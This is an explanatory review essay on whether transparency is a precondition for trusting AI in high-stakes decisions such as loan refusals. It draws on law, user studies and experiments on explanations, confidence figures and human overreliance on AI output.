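# Transparency as a Condition for Trusting and Using AI in High-Stakes Decisions

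## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Banks, hospitals, courts and employers use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who gets a loan, which scan needs a second look, who waits for trial in jail and who gets a job interview. Under many laws and ethics codes, and in the view of many researchers, AI should be used this way only if people can assess its outputs and find its errors. The usual term for this requirement is transparency, the availability of information about an AI system or its output that a given person can use to assess it. One kind of transparency is an explanation, a statement of why a system produced a particular output. Other kinds include test results and a notice that AI was used in the decision.

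The claim concerns high-stakes decisions, meaning those whose errors seriously harm someone's health, liberty, income or rights. The textbook chapter *Transparency and Accountability* gives lending, hiring, housing and predictions of reoffending as examples. It contrasts them with spell checking, advertising and music recommendation, where automation without explanation could be acceptable.

### Where the idea comes from

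The demand is older than machine learning. In the 1970s, American lenders were adopting credit scoring, in which a formula gives points for facts about the applicant, such as length of employment, and the lender decides based on the total. Congress gave consumers access to their credit reports in 1970 and outlawed some forms of discrimination in lending in 1974. The *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* then entitled refused applicants to the "specific reasons" for the refusal. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) recounts that a 1976 Senate report gave two purposes for this requirement. Applicants would learn where their credit standing fell short, and lenders who knew they had to explain their decisions would be less inclined to discriminate.

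The debate revived in the 2010s, when organisations began to use machine learning for decisions of this kind. A machine-learning system derives its rules from a large set of examples, and these rules can be far more complex than any a programmer would write. Critics called such systems black boxes, a term Frank Pasquale used in the title of his 2015 book *The Black Box Society*. Principles and laws followed. According to *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (2025), these include the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and Article 13 of the EU AI Act. Under both, systems should be transparent enough for users to interpret their output appropriately. The risk framework of NIST, the American standards institute, lists transparency as a key property of trustworthy AI. Researchers often start from the same idea. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review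 of papers from two AI ethics conferences, found that one recurring theme was transparency as a foundation of trustworthiness.

### The argument, step by step

In full, the argument has six steps.

1. People who deal with an AI system get information about it, or about its output, that they can use.
2. With that information a user, the person who reads the output and acts on it, can check whether the output is right.
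3. Checking catches errors on which the user would otherwise have acted.
4. Users who catch errors learn when to believe the system, so their trust comes to match its reliability.
5. An organisation may use AI for a high-stakes decision only if its users' trust matches the system's reliability in this way.
6. The information in step 1 also lets the people affected object to a decision, and lets outside bodies trace an error to the developer that built the system or the deployer that put it to use, and hold that organisation accountable.

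Accountability here means a relation in which someone must explain their conduct to a body that can question, judge and sanction them. Accountability depends only on step 1. If doctors who see a system's reasons miss as many of its errors as doctors who do not, step 3 fails for those doctors, and so do steps 4 and 5, which depend on it. But an investigator could still use the same information after a patient came to harm. Unlike the other steps, step 5 is a judgement about what organisations may do, so no experiment can settle it alone.

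Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, critics of the transparency ideal whom Selbst and Barocas quote, give a shorter version: "observation produces insights which create the knowledge required to govern". Selbst and Barocas object that we cannot assume this progression, since observers often need prior knowledge to understand a disclosure. Problems can arise as early as the move from step 1 to step 2. In *Trust in Transparency* (2025), a user study of explainable AI, one participant who saw the system's accuracy figure asked, "Is an accuracy score of 85% even good?" Another could not tell what the confidence scores meant.

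### Necessary, sufficient or helpful

People who call transparency a precondition for trusting AI may mean any of three things, and different evidence bears on each.

They may mean that it is necessary, so that nobody is justified in trusting a system with a high-stakes decision without transparency. A single sound counterexample would refute this. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) proposes one from medicine. Doctors have used acetaminophen (paracetamol) safely for decades on the basis of clinical testing, although nobody fully understands how it works. The paper recommends that experts similarly verify AI outputs instead of explaining to users how the system works internally. But it addresses only explanations that a second method produces after the fact for complex models, and it expressly leaves aside transparency in general. People also use clinical trial results as information to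 assess a drug, so the example counts against the necessity of explanations but is only weak evidence against the necessity of transparency in the wider sense. The track record of well-tested opaque systems is the most important evidence for assessing this reading.

The second meaning is that transparency is sufficient, so that people who have the information will catch the errors and trust the system as much as it deserves. Selbst and Barocas reject this for explanations, which they call "necessary but not sufficient" for the aims of law and policy, and *Trust in Transparency* finds transparency "far from sufficient" for trust. Lawmakers who require only disclosure still assume something close to this view. Experiments can test the assumption by showing people a system's reasons and counting how many wrong outputs they still accept.

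The weakest reading of the claim is only that transparency helps. To test this, researchers have to compare people who have the information with people who don't. The comparison could show that transparency helps or hurts, since an explanation might persuade a user to accept a wrong answer.

The word "trust" is also ambiguous. One person may mean that people *will not* trust a system they cannot assess, while another may mean that they *should not*. Surveys of attitudes can help test the first statement, but the second needs evidence about errors, because people can be content with a system that misleads them.

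### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude: someone who would be harmed if the system failed believes that it will do what is needed. Reliance is the behaviour of following the system's output. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, describe how the two can differ. A person may have to rely on a system they trust little. Another may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them.

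The aim in high-stakes work is appropriate reliance, which means following correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones, so more reliance is not always better. A user who follows every output of a very accurate system without judging any of them will usually be right, but will also follow the wrong outputs.

| | User follows the output | User rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is correct** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
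| **Output is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance, through a corrective override |

A researcher can place a decision in this table only by knowing the right answer and recording what the user did, and a questionnaire about trust provides neither. Raees and Papangelis narrowed 729 search results to 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance with objective metrics. Twenty of those studies used novices, so this research is only indirect evidence of how a radiologist or a judge would behave.

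### One loan refusal, three audiences

Information about AI can concern a single output, the system itself, or the organisation behind it. People who must work with AI often want more than an account of one output. The chapter *Transparency and Accountability* describes a study of what radiologists would want to know before trusting a system for cancer prognosis. The radiologists asked how it compared with human experts, what data its developers had trained it on, and whether it used information that radiologists could not see. Selbst and Barocas extend the inquiry to the organisation. They argue that understanding why a model has the rules it does requires records of how people developed it, including the options they considered and dropped.

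What a person needs also depends on their role. For example, a bank's AI system might give an applicant a score just under the cutoff, and a loan officer might then refuse the loan.

The loan officer is the user and wants to know whether the score is right in this case. It would help to see the data behind the score, the factors that lowered it, and the system's error rate for similar applicants. If the system has treated a seasonal worker's winter break as unemployment, the officer can notice this and override the score.

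The applicant is the decision subject, the person the decision is about. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018) write in *Explaining Explanations in AI* that such a person is likely to ask: "Am I being treated fairly?" and "What could I do differently to get a favourable outcome next time?" The applicant therefore needs to know the reasons for the refusal and see the data. Colorado will require part of this. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that, from 1 January 2027, banks there must disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data the AI used to deny a loan, and give them a way to correct mistakes.

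Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) point out, however, in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, that the "principal reasons" in American credit notices highlight some factors and withhold others. Even a partial list should be faithful, meaning that the factors on it actually produced the output. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders this in *Circular 2023-03* (2023), which it has since archived.

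An outside examiner, such as a regulator or an auditor, is instead concerned with whether the bank refuses some groups more often than others without good cause. According to *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026), an article on the payments news site PYMNTS, the Federal Reserve warned in November 2026 that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending. A lender that never asks about race may still use data that stand in for it. To check for unequal refusals, the examiner needs the outcomes of many applications, sorted by group. As Selbst and Barocas explain, the applicant's notice is not enough, because it covers one refusal and doesn't show how often the bank refuses anyone else. The examiner's statistics, in turn, would not help an applicant whose file contains the wrong employment date.

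Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, base their definition of transparency on this dependence on roles. They call a system transparent to someone to the degree that it holds answers to the questions that person's role entitles them to ask. They developed this definition using an AI recruitment tool that a municipality was assessing before adoption. A candidate asks why she was rejected, a recruiter where the scores came from, and an auditor whether all candidates are treated equally. The answers may be split between two organisations. If one firm built the bank's scoring model and the bank chose the cutoff, neither organisation's documents are enough to explain the refusal. Brännström and colleagues deliberately set aside whether the person can understand the answer, but a loan applicant needs an answer she can understand.

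Current transparency practice serves some groups much better than others. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, surveyed 400 people (250 end-users, 94 builders and 56 policymakers) about generative AI, which produces text or images on request. They rated the importance of 13 features, such as source citations, confidence indicators and independent audits, and reported whether a tool they used offered each one. All three groups wanted much the same from transparency, chiefly accuracy and privacy. But on a 100-point scale, importance exceeded perceived availability by 35 points for end-users, compared with 22 for policymakers and 17 for builders. (A chart in the study gives these gaps as 35.6, 23.0 and 19.4.) Only 28% of end-users thought current practice reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers.

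Higher stakes also changed what people asked for. In a low-stakes scenario, 12% of end-users put usage limits (a statement of what the system should and should not be used for) among their three most useful features, compared with 44% in a health scenario. The survey recorded what people noticed, so some of the gap may come from builders knowing where to look. It also had no group of decision subjects, such as refused borrowers, who may never see the tool.

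### Complexity and secrecy

A system is opaque when people cannot explain its outputs, either because it is too complex or because its owner keeps its workings secret. These two kinds of opacity look the same to a refused applicant, but they call for different remedies.

Secrecy can mean that people don't know a system exists. *Transparency and Accountability* cites a 2015 study in which 62% of Facebook users did not know that the company automatically curated their feeds. Or people may know that a system exists but have no access to its workings. Selbst and Barocas mention that firms justify this by saying that the method is a trade secret, or that applicants who knew it would manipulate their data to get a better score. Disclosure removes secrecy, and it can be limited to certain people, since a regulator can inspect a model that competitors never see.

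Disclosure does little to make a complex model understandable. Selbst and Barocas take an example from the legal scholar Winnie Taylor, who described a real credit-scoring system of the 1970s. Applicants got 39 points if they had lived at their address for less than six months, 30 if they had lived there for between six months and about a year and a half, and 27 from then until nearly three and a half years. They could not get back to 39 until they had stayed for seven and a half years. People find a model easier to follow when it has few inputs and the score changes steadily with each one, always in the same direction and without jumps. This rule uses only one input, yet the score changes unevenly, reverses direction and jumps. Once many such inputs interact, nobody can work through the model in their head, even if every line of it is disclosed.

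The remedies for complexity are therefore technical. Developers can build a simpler model, approximate the complex one with a simpler description, pick out the factors that mattered most in one decision, or let people change the inputs and see how the output changes. But a summary of a complex model leaves something out, and a full account may overwhelm the reader. The Federal Reserve Board advised that listing more than four reasons in a credit notice was unlikely to help an applicant.

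A rule can be public and simple and still not make sense to the person reading it. Selbst and Barocas call such rules nonintuitive. They borrow an example from the law professor Paul Ohm, who imagined marketers choosing which shoes to advertise to people by the fruit they eat for breakfast. The rule is easy to follow, but nobody can say why it should work. Lenders value machine learning partly because it finds patterns that people would not have guessed, so a strange rule may be a discovery or a mistake. A loan officer with the 1970s residence table could reproduce an applicant's points exactly and still not know whether 27 points was too low.

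## How a user finds an error in an AI output

To learn whether an AI system's score is wrong, a loan officer has to compare it with evidence from outside the system, because reproducing the score only confirms that the system followed its own rule. The officer needs a reason to doubt the score, access to outside evidence, the time and skill to compare the two, and the power to act on the result.

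*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on how people deal with false answers from AI, distinguishes two ways users come to doubt an answer. They may notice something odd in it, or they may already know that AI often gets that kind of content wrong. In the case of the seasonal worker whose winter break the bank's system treated as unemployment, the officer might doubt the score because the file shows a job at a campsite and the same gap every winter. Or she might know in advance that the system handles seasonal work badly. Relying on noticing something odd is unreliable, because a false answer can be worded as fluently and confidently as a true one.

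Next the officer needs evidence. She could ring the employer or ask for last year's payslips. A summary that the system wrote from the same file wouldn't help, because it would probably repeat the mistake. She also has to know what the bank counts as steady employment and have ten minutes to spare. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives lack of time, and lack of training in where systems tend to fail, as reasons why even skilled professionals accept plausible wrong outputs. Finally, the bank has to let her change the decision. Finding the error doesn't help the applicant if the bank's software locks a refusal or the officer's manager holds every override against her.

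Blanchard and colleagues point out that a user may doubt an AI's answer without checking it, check it and miss the error, or reject it without having found anything wrong. Nearly every study they reviewed measured whether people followed the answer, and few measured doubt or checking directly. So when people in an experiment follow wrong answers, we often can't tell whether they never doubted them or checked them and missed the errors.

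Even a user who catches every error may not know the right answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes two hypothetical people, Avery and Blake, who sort pictures into 1,000 categories with the help of an AI system that is right only 10% of the time. Both can always tell whether the system is right, and when it is wrong they sort the picture themselves. Avery, who is 80% accurate alone, reaches 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% with the system. Blake, who is 50% accurate alone, reaches 55%.

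### When a check is worth making

Checking costs time, so nobody checks everything. On average, a check pays when

**chance of error × chance that the check finds it × loss avoided > cost of the check**

Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of the bank's refusals are wrong, that calling the employer would expose 80% of those errors, and that each wrong refusal costs the applicant and the bank a combined €2,000. A call then saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × €2,000 = €80 and takes €15 of the officer's time, so she should make it. Over 1,000 refusals, the calls would cost €15,000 and save €80,000 by catching 40 of the 50 errors.

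The same officer might sensibly skip the call if she held a false belief or lacked the right evidence:

| The officer's situation | Chance of error | Chance the check finds it | Value of the check | Cost | Does she check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the error rate and can ring the employer | 0.05 | 0.8 | €80 | €15 | Yes |
| Wrongly believes errors are ten times rarer | 0.005 | 0.8 | €8 | €15 | No |
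| Knows the error rate but can consult only the system's own file | 0.05 | 0.1 | €10 | €15 | No |

An officer who thinks errors are rare needs to know how often the system fails. Another officer may already know this but have only the system's file to check the output against. Warning her to be careful would not help, because she needs evidence from outside the file, such as a payslip or a phone number she can call.

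Whether an officer makes the call also depends on whose loss the officer counts. With these figures, the call breaks even at a loss of €375, so an officer who bears, or cares about, less than €375 of the €2,000 will not make it. The applicant bears much of the harm from a wrong refusal but doesn't decide whether anyone checks it.

The rule also leaves out any damage that checking does. If the call also led the officer to overturn 5% of the correct refusals, and each of those mistakes also cost €2,000, the damage would average 0.95 × 0.05 × €2,000 = €95 per refusal, more than the €80 gained. When correct outputs far outnumber wrong ones, even a small rate of false alarms can cancel the benefit of checking.

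### Explanations that a user can verify

Information about an output can make the output easier to check or make the check more likely to find an error. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves an individual decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer.

Their main example is an AI system that says a maze has a way out. Without more information, a person can only trust the answer or solve the maze. If the system also draws the route, the person can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall, which is much quicker than searching for a route. The drawn route can only confirm the answer, though, because a route that runs through a wall doesn't prove that no other route exists.

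The form of an explanation matters less than whether it lets the user check the answer. Fok and Weld compare two cases in which a system highlights text. In the first, a user asks where Albert Einstein was born, and the system highlights a sentence from a trusted source that gives Ulm. The user can check the answer from that sentence alone. In the second, a user asks whether a film review is favourable. The system answers yes and highlights the praise for the special effects, but the reviewer later calls the film terrible. The highlighted words may be the ones that led to the system's answer, but the user still has to read the whole review to catch the error.

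Fok and Weld connect this to older psychological research by Laughlin and Adamopoulos on when one member of a group can convince the others of a correct answer. Four conditions have to hold:

- The group shares a language or a mathematical system in which to state the problem.
- The available information is sufficient for a solution.
- Members who could not solve the problem themselves can recognise a correct solution.
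- The member with the solution has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

A maze meets all of these conditions, but a loan forecast does not because the information is never sufficient. Two applicants may have identical files and scores, and one may repay while the other defaults, so no explanation lets a loan officer verify at the time of the decision that an applicant would default. She can still check the facts behind the forecast, such as employment dates, and correct any errors she finds.

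To support their argument, Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanation allowed verification in five, and in all five, people working with the AI system did better than both the system alone and people alone. They could not credit the explanation with such a gain in any of the other 24. But they did the sorting themselves, after the experiments' results had been published. The five also come from trivia, other question-answering tasks and mazes, while the tasks closest to high-stakes decisions, such as lending, pretrial detention and sepsis treatment, are all among the other 24.

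Experiments that vary how hard the same answer is to check give stronger evidence. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five such studies with 731 people in total. Participants chose which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. This was close to the 83.5% accuracy of people working alone in pilot tests. The mazes were 10 × 10, 25 × 25 or 50 × 50 squares. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the route, either as a highlighted line or as written directions ("left, up, right, up"). Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

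In the largest mazes, people who saw the highlighted line followed fewer wrong AI suggestions than people who saw only the exit. The line made no clear difference in the small and medium mazes. Solving a small maze takes about as little effort as checking a suggestion, so the line saved people almost no effort. The written directions did not help at any size, although they gave the same route. People had to translate each word into a step on the grid, and many evidently didn't do this. A complete and accurate disclosure can therefore fail to reduce overreliance.

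The researchers then made the errors obvious by turning the line blue after it crossed a wall. Overreliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw this version. In another study they varied the reward, and participants followed fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent, which fits the rule about the effort of checking. People would also pay for easier checking. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes how participants could do mazes alone for a set sum or accept less money and get the system's help. They valued the help more when the maze was harder. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is a choice rather than an inevitable flaw of human thinking, and that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from a right answer.

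The maze studies make explanations look more useful than they may be in practice, because the researchers designed every wrong answer to come with a visible flaw. A real system can give a wrong answer with a justification that looks flawless. The studies show that people will check an answer when checking is easy and conclusive, but they don't show how often explanations allow such a check in a bank or a hospital.

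### Sources

A source is the most direct help, since it can supply evidence from outside the system. Its value depends on whether people open it and how they use it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI system's verdicts on eight factual claims, for example that a windmill could never generate as much energy as went into building it. Half the verdicts were wrong. Participants had five minutes per claim and chose either to use the verdict or to do more research. The two documents on which the system had based its verdict were one click away in the same window.

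64% of participants opened both documents for every claim they judged, and only three people opened neither. In earlier studies, where a link led away from the page, people clicked only 10–28% of the time. The studies differ in other ways, but the contrast fits the idea that even a little extra effort discourages people from checking.

Participants nevertheless used 35.7% of the wrong verdicts, compared with 73.4% of the correct ones. Also seeing the system's reasoning made no significant difference to either figure. Evidently, people can open a document and still miss the error. The figures probably overstate how well people would do at work. These participants had no task except judging the system, and it was wrong half the time, so checking was far more likely to reveal an error than it would be with a system that errs once in twenty outputs. Some of those who chose more research may also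 have been unsure without having found an error. Since every participant had access to the documents, the experiment can't show how many more wrong verdicts people would have used without them.

The researchers removed the names of the publications from the documents so that people's opinions of particular outlets wouldn't affect the results. Participants complained about this and looked for other signs of quality. Some gave more credit to documents with statistics in them, regardless of who had produced the numbers. Users need to know where an extract comes from to judge it as evidence.

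### Confidence figures

Many systems attach a confidence percentage to an answer. Users can use this figure to find the outputs most likely to be wrong, but it contains no evidence about the case. It is useful only if it is well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the answers marked "90%" are right.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied confidence figures in two trivia tournaments where 23 experienced players teamed up with 16 AI systems. On some questions, the human players first agreed on their own answer, then saw the answers of two AI teammates, each with a confidence figure and an explanation, before settling on a final answer. This produced 1,440 decisions about whether to adopt an AI suggestion. When the humans and the AI disagreed, the AI's confidence was almost useless for telling who was right.

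In one question, players had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. The humans correctly answered nitrogen. One AI teammate also answered nitrogen, with 87% confidence, but the other answered carbon, with 93%. The explanation for carbon described the right method but contained an arithmetic error, which anyone could find by redoing the sum (boron is element 5 and fluorine is element 9, so the midpoint is element 7, nitrogen). The team kept nitrogen. Across the tournaments, explanations that cited specific clues from the question helped players abandon wrong answers 12% more often.

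People respond to confidence figures even when the figures don't indicate whether a verdict is correct. Warren and colleagues balanced their claims so that high certainty accompanied wrong verdicts as often as correct ones. Participants still used 62.6% of the high-certainty verdicts, compared with 46.5% of the others.

Confidence can also lead people to reject an AI system's judgement. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, asked 373 people to judge whether written accounts of events such as car accidents were true. Each participant saw ten accounts, each with a fictitious AI system's judgement marked on a slider from certain lie to certain truth, and gave their own judgement on an identical slider. The system was right 89% of the time for some participants and 54% of the time for others.

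When the system called an account a lie, people moved their own slider an average of 19 points towards the truth on a 100-point scale. When it called an account true, they moved only about 5 points towards a lie. The more confident the accusation, the further they departed from it. This is partly because anyone who hesitates to use the ends of a scale will land further from an extreme score. But that hesitation would affect both kinds of judgement, and the departures grew with confidence only for accusations. The researchers suggest that people assume honesty by default and worry about the social consequences of calling someone a liar. Participants also tended to overrate their own ability to spot lies.

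Departing from the accurate system's advice made people less accurate than the system. The researchers measured performance by the probability that a randomly chosen true account gets a more truthful rating than a randomly chosen lie, so guessing scores 0.50. The accurate system scored 0.90 alone, and the people it advised scored 0.76. With the weak system, people scored 0.57 and the system 0.54, not a significant difference. In an earlier lie-detection study that Loconte and colleagues describe, a machine alone was right 69% of the time, but accuracy fell to chance when people could overrule or adjust its judgements.

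All these participants could override the system, and many had a reason to doubt it. But they had no evidence beyond the text of the account, and people reading such texts do little better than chance. Their overrides were the false alarms that the simple rule leaves out.

### Alternative answers

A user who sees only one answer has nothing to prompt her to think of another, so showing her the AI's second choice as well might help. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, using questions on which the AI model GPT-5-mini was least confident. Members of the public answered the questions either on their own or after seeing the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. The questions included academic problems, long reading passages, and conversations in which someone might be lying.

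When people saw the two answers, they were right 38.3% of the time, up from 28.4% and just above the model's own 37.7%. They had mainly learned to copy correct answers. On the 46 questions the model had answered correctly, human accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points, or about eight more right answers. On the 76 questions it had got wrong, human accuracy rose by 5.3 points, or about four more right answers, which could be chance.

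Participants tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct, rather than weigh one against the other. The suggestions helped most when they reduced the work of checking, for instance by narrowing a long text to one hypothesis the reader could look up. On tedious tasks, people used the suggestions to avoid checking at all.

The participants were lay people, and most non-specialists would be unable to answer many of the questions. A doctor might well do better with two candidate diagnoses, because she knows which test would tell them apart. A user without such knowledge who sees a second answer has a reason to doubt the first but no way to choose between them.

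A second opinion can also reinforce a mistake. In the trivia tournaments, Gor and colleagues looked at cases in which the humans started with a wrong answer and one of their two AI teammates offered the correct one. When the other AI teammate repeated the humans' mistake, the humans failed to switch to the correct answer 64.5% of the time.

### Known failure patterns

Knowing where a system tends to fail helps a user decide which outputs to check, because the user can expect more errors in some cases and fewer in others. The system's overall error rate doesn't help with this choice because it is the same for every output. A bank officer who knows that the system misreads seasonal work can check those files and skip most of the others.

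Blanchard and colleagues found information about where a system tends to fail more promising than general warnings, though they say the evidence for it is still limited. In one study they reviewed, a notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students responded to its diagnostic advice. In another, descriptions of where a system tended to fail helped people detect errors in three kinds of task.

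Developers do not always know or publish these patterns, so users often have to work them out from experience. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested whether people do this. They showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written requests. The tool failed on one, three or five of the diagrams, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the right to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success.

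Participants bid less when the tool failed more often, an average of 27 cents after one error in ten, 24 after three and 21 after five. The kind of diagram it failed on made no significant difference to bids, which averaged 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 after errors on complex ones. Bids fell by only six cents between one error and five. Someone who expected the tool's record to continue, and cared only about the average payoff, would have lowered their maximum bid by 20 cents, from 45 to 25. Participants had to write their own requests, so doubts about their own skill may have lowered every bid.

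The expert trivia players did better. On questions where speed counted, they could mute an AI teammate to stop it from answering before they did. Gor and colleagues found that teams muted up to 30% more on subjects at which the AI systems were weak, such as music and spatial reasoning. Muting raised the scores of eight of the nine teams, and those eight achieved 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. But 73% of the muting decisions came later than they should have, often after the AI teammate had lost the team points.

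The players learned quickly because they heard the right answer within moments and lost points for every mistake. A loan officer who wrongly refuses an applicant may never learn of the mistake, since nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid. Users in such work can hardly discover failure patterns from experience, so someone who can see the outcomes of many decisions has to find the patterns and tell them.

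### Better systems and less careful users

A more accurate AI system can lead to worse decisions if people check its output less because they expect fewer errors. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess job applications with the help of an AI system. Some worked with a system that was 85% accurate and others with one that was 75% accurate. Those with the better system spent less time and effort on the applications and made less accurate assessments than those with the weaker one.

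A hypothetical example shows how recruiters can end up with more errors when they use a more accurate system. Out of 100 recommendations, the better system makes 15 errors and the weaker one makes 25. If recruiters accept everything from the better system, all 15 errors remain. With the weaker system, they are wary enough to find and correct 80% of the errors, which leaves five.

The result means that a bank can't expect both the accuracy of its system and the vigilance its officers showed before the system arrived, because users look less closely when a system has a good record. This is not a reason to buy worse systems. With equally careful users, the better system would have led to better decisions, and at some level of accuracy a system that nobody checks will beat one that people check imperfectly.

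### Invented citations in court

Lawyers using chatbots have missed errors that were easy to find because they did not check for them. A chatbot asked for legal precedents may invent cases with plausible names and references. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2023 case in which lawyers submitted a court brief containing six citations to decisions that did not exist. According to Blanchard and colleagues, courts in several jurisdictions have since sanctioned lawyers for filings with fabricated authorities, treating these as failures by the lawyers to verify their work rather than as excusable errors by a tool.

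A fabricated citation is one of the easiest errors to find, because a lawyer can search for the case in a legal database and see that it isn't there. Lawyers have the skill and access to do this, and full authority to delete the citation. If checking a brief costs €50 and a fabricated citation costs the lawyer and the client €5,000 (invented figures again), the search pays for itself when at least one brief in a hundred contains a fabrication. Checking whether a real case supports the argument takes longer, because someone has to read the case.

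So neither the effort of checking nor a lack of evidence explains these filings. The lawyers in the 2023 case did not know that the citations were false, and apparently did not suspect it strongly enough to search a database. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest one reason: language models imitate the way experts write, including their use of citations, and readers take this as a sign of authority. A citation is normally a sign that someone has already looked the matter up, so an invented one removes the doubt that would have led a reader to check it.

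Nobody knows how often lawyers fail to check AI output. Ibrahim and colleagues studied the wider problem by using three language models to classify 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. Reports of people relying on AI without adequate verification increased between 2015 and 2025 as AI use spread. But the database includes only failures that somebody noticed and reported, so it omits both the briefs in which a lawyer looked up every case and the fabrications that nobody found.

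Courts are also unusually good at exposing this kind of error, because a brief goes to an opponent who gains by discrediting it and to a judge who can search the same databases. But when a bank's system misclassifies a winter break as unemployment, the loan officer may be the only person who could notice, unless the bank shows the applicant the information the system used.

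## What happens when people are shown the system's reasons

Researchers have tested whether car buyers, doctors, contest judges and students reject more of an AI system's wrong outputs when they also see its reasons. In most of these experiments, people who saw the reasons followed the system at least as often as people who saw only its outputs, and were no better at telling when it was wrong.

### Four outcomes and a formula

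Of the four possible outcomes (correct or wrong advice, followed or rejected), two leave the user right: following correct advice and, if there are only two possible answers, rejecting wrong advice. Therefore:

**accuracy of final decisions = AI accuracy × rate of following correct advice + AI error rate × rate of rejecting wrong advice**

The last rate in the formula, the rate of corrective overrides, shows whether people catch errors. Final accuracy doesn't show this, because a user who never catches an error can still be right most of the time.

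Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, measured both rates in an experiment on used-car prices. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria, all with some experience of buying or judging used cars, whether the asking prices in online listings were reasonable or too high. Three car experts had decided the correct answers beforehand. Everyone saw the photographs, the specifications and the verdict of an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Half the participants also saw two partial verdicts from the system, one based only on the photographs and the other only on the specifications. Half of each group also got short written explanations, so 60 people saw each of the four displays.

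Out of every 100 decisions, the outcomes were:

| Display | Correct advice followed | Correct advice rejected | Wrong advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 50.8 | 24.2 | 14.1 | 10.9 | 61.8% |
| Verdict and partial verdicts | 54.1 | 20.9 | 15.9 | 9.1 | 63.1% |
| Verdict and explanation | 53.9 | 21.1 | 15.0 | 10.0 | 63.9% |
| All of these | 58.0 | 17.0 | 16.1 | 8.9 | 66.9% |

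With the least detailed display, people followed 67.8% of the correct advice and rejected 43.8% of the wrong advice. Since 75% of the advice was correct, final accuracy works out to 0.75 × 67.8% + 0.25 × 43.8% = 61.8%. With the most detailed display, the rates were 77.4% and 35.4%, which gives 0.75 × 77.4% + 0.25 × 35.4% = 66.9%. Final accuracy rose by about five points even though people rejected a smaller share of the wrong advice.

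People shown the fullest display agreed with the system more than those shown the barest, but were hardly better at telling good advice from bad. With the barest display, people followed 67.8% of the correct advice and 56.2% of the wrong advice, a gap of 11.6 points. With the fullest display, the gap was 12.8 points. Final accuracy alone would therefore overstate how much the fuller display improved people's judgement of the system. All four groups also did worse than the system alone, which was right 75% of the time.

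Some of these differences could be due to chance. The rise in final accuracy from the barest to the fullest display was statistically significant (p = 0.011), meaning a difference this large would be unlikely if the displays had no effect. Across the four displays, people's responses to correct advice differed significantly (p = 0.0008), but their responses to wrong advice did not (p = 0.218), so the fall in rejections of wrong advice from 43.8% to 35.4% is not firmly established. Only a quarter of the decisions involved wrong advice, which made a real change harder to detect.

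Mishra and colleagues then looked at each addition separately. People who saw the partial verdicts rejected 35.8% of wrong advice, significantly less than the 41.9% rejected by people who did not see them (p = 0.040). The partial verdicts had no significant effect on final accuracy. The written explanations raised final accuracy by about three points (p = 0.025) because people followed more of the correct advice. The explanations did not significantly change how much wrong advice people rejected (37.7% with explanations and 40.0% without).

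When the partial verdicts agreed with each other, people who saw them followed more correct advice (80.0% instead of 70.8%) and rejected less wrong advice (25.0% instead of 37.5%). When the verdicts conflicted, seeing them changed almost nothing, even though the researchers had chosen the listings so that the system was right equally often in both situations. Participants apparently treated agreement as a second opinion, although all the verdicts came from the same AI model and could share its mistakes. Participants who knew more about cars rejected more of the wrong advice.

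### Who gains when people follow more

Following more advice improves final accuracy if the system is right often enough. If people changed their behaviour exactly as they did between the barest and fullest displays, accuracy would fall only if the system was right less than about 47% of the time. Most systems in serious use do better than that on average.

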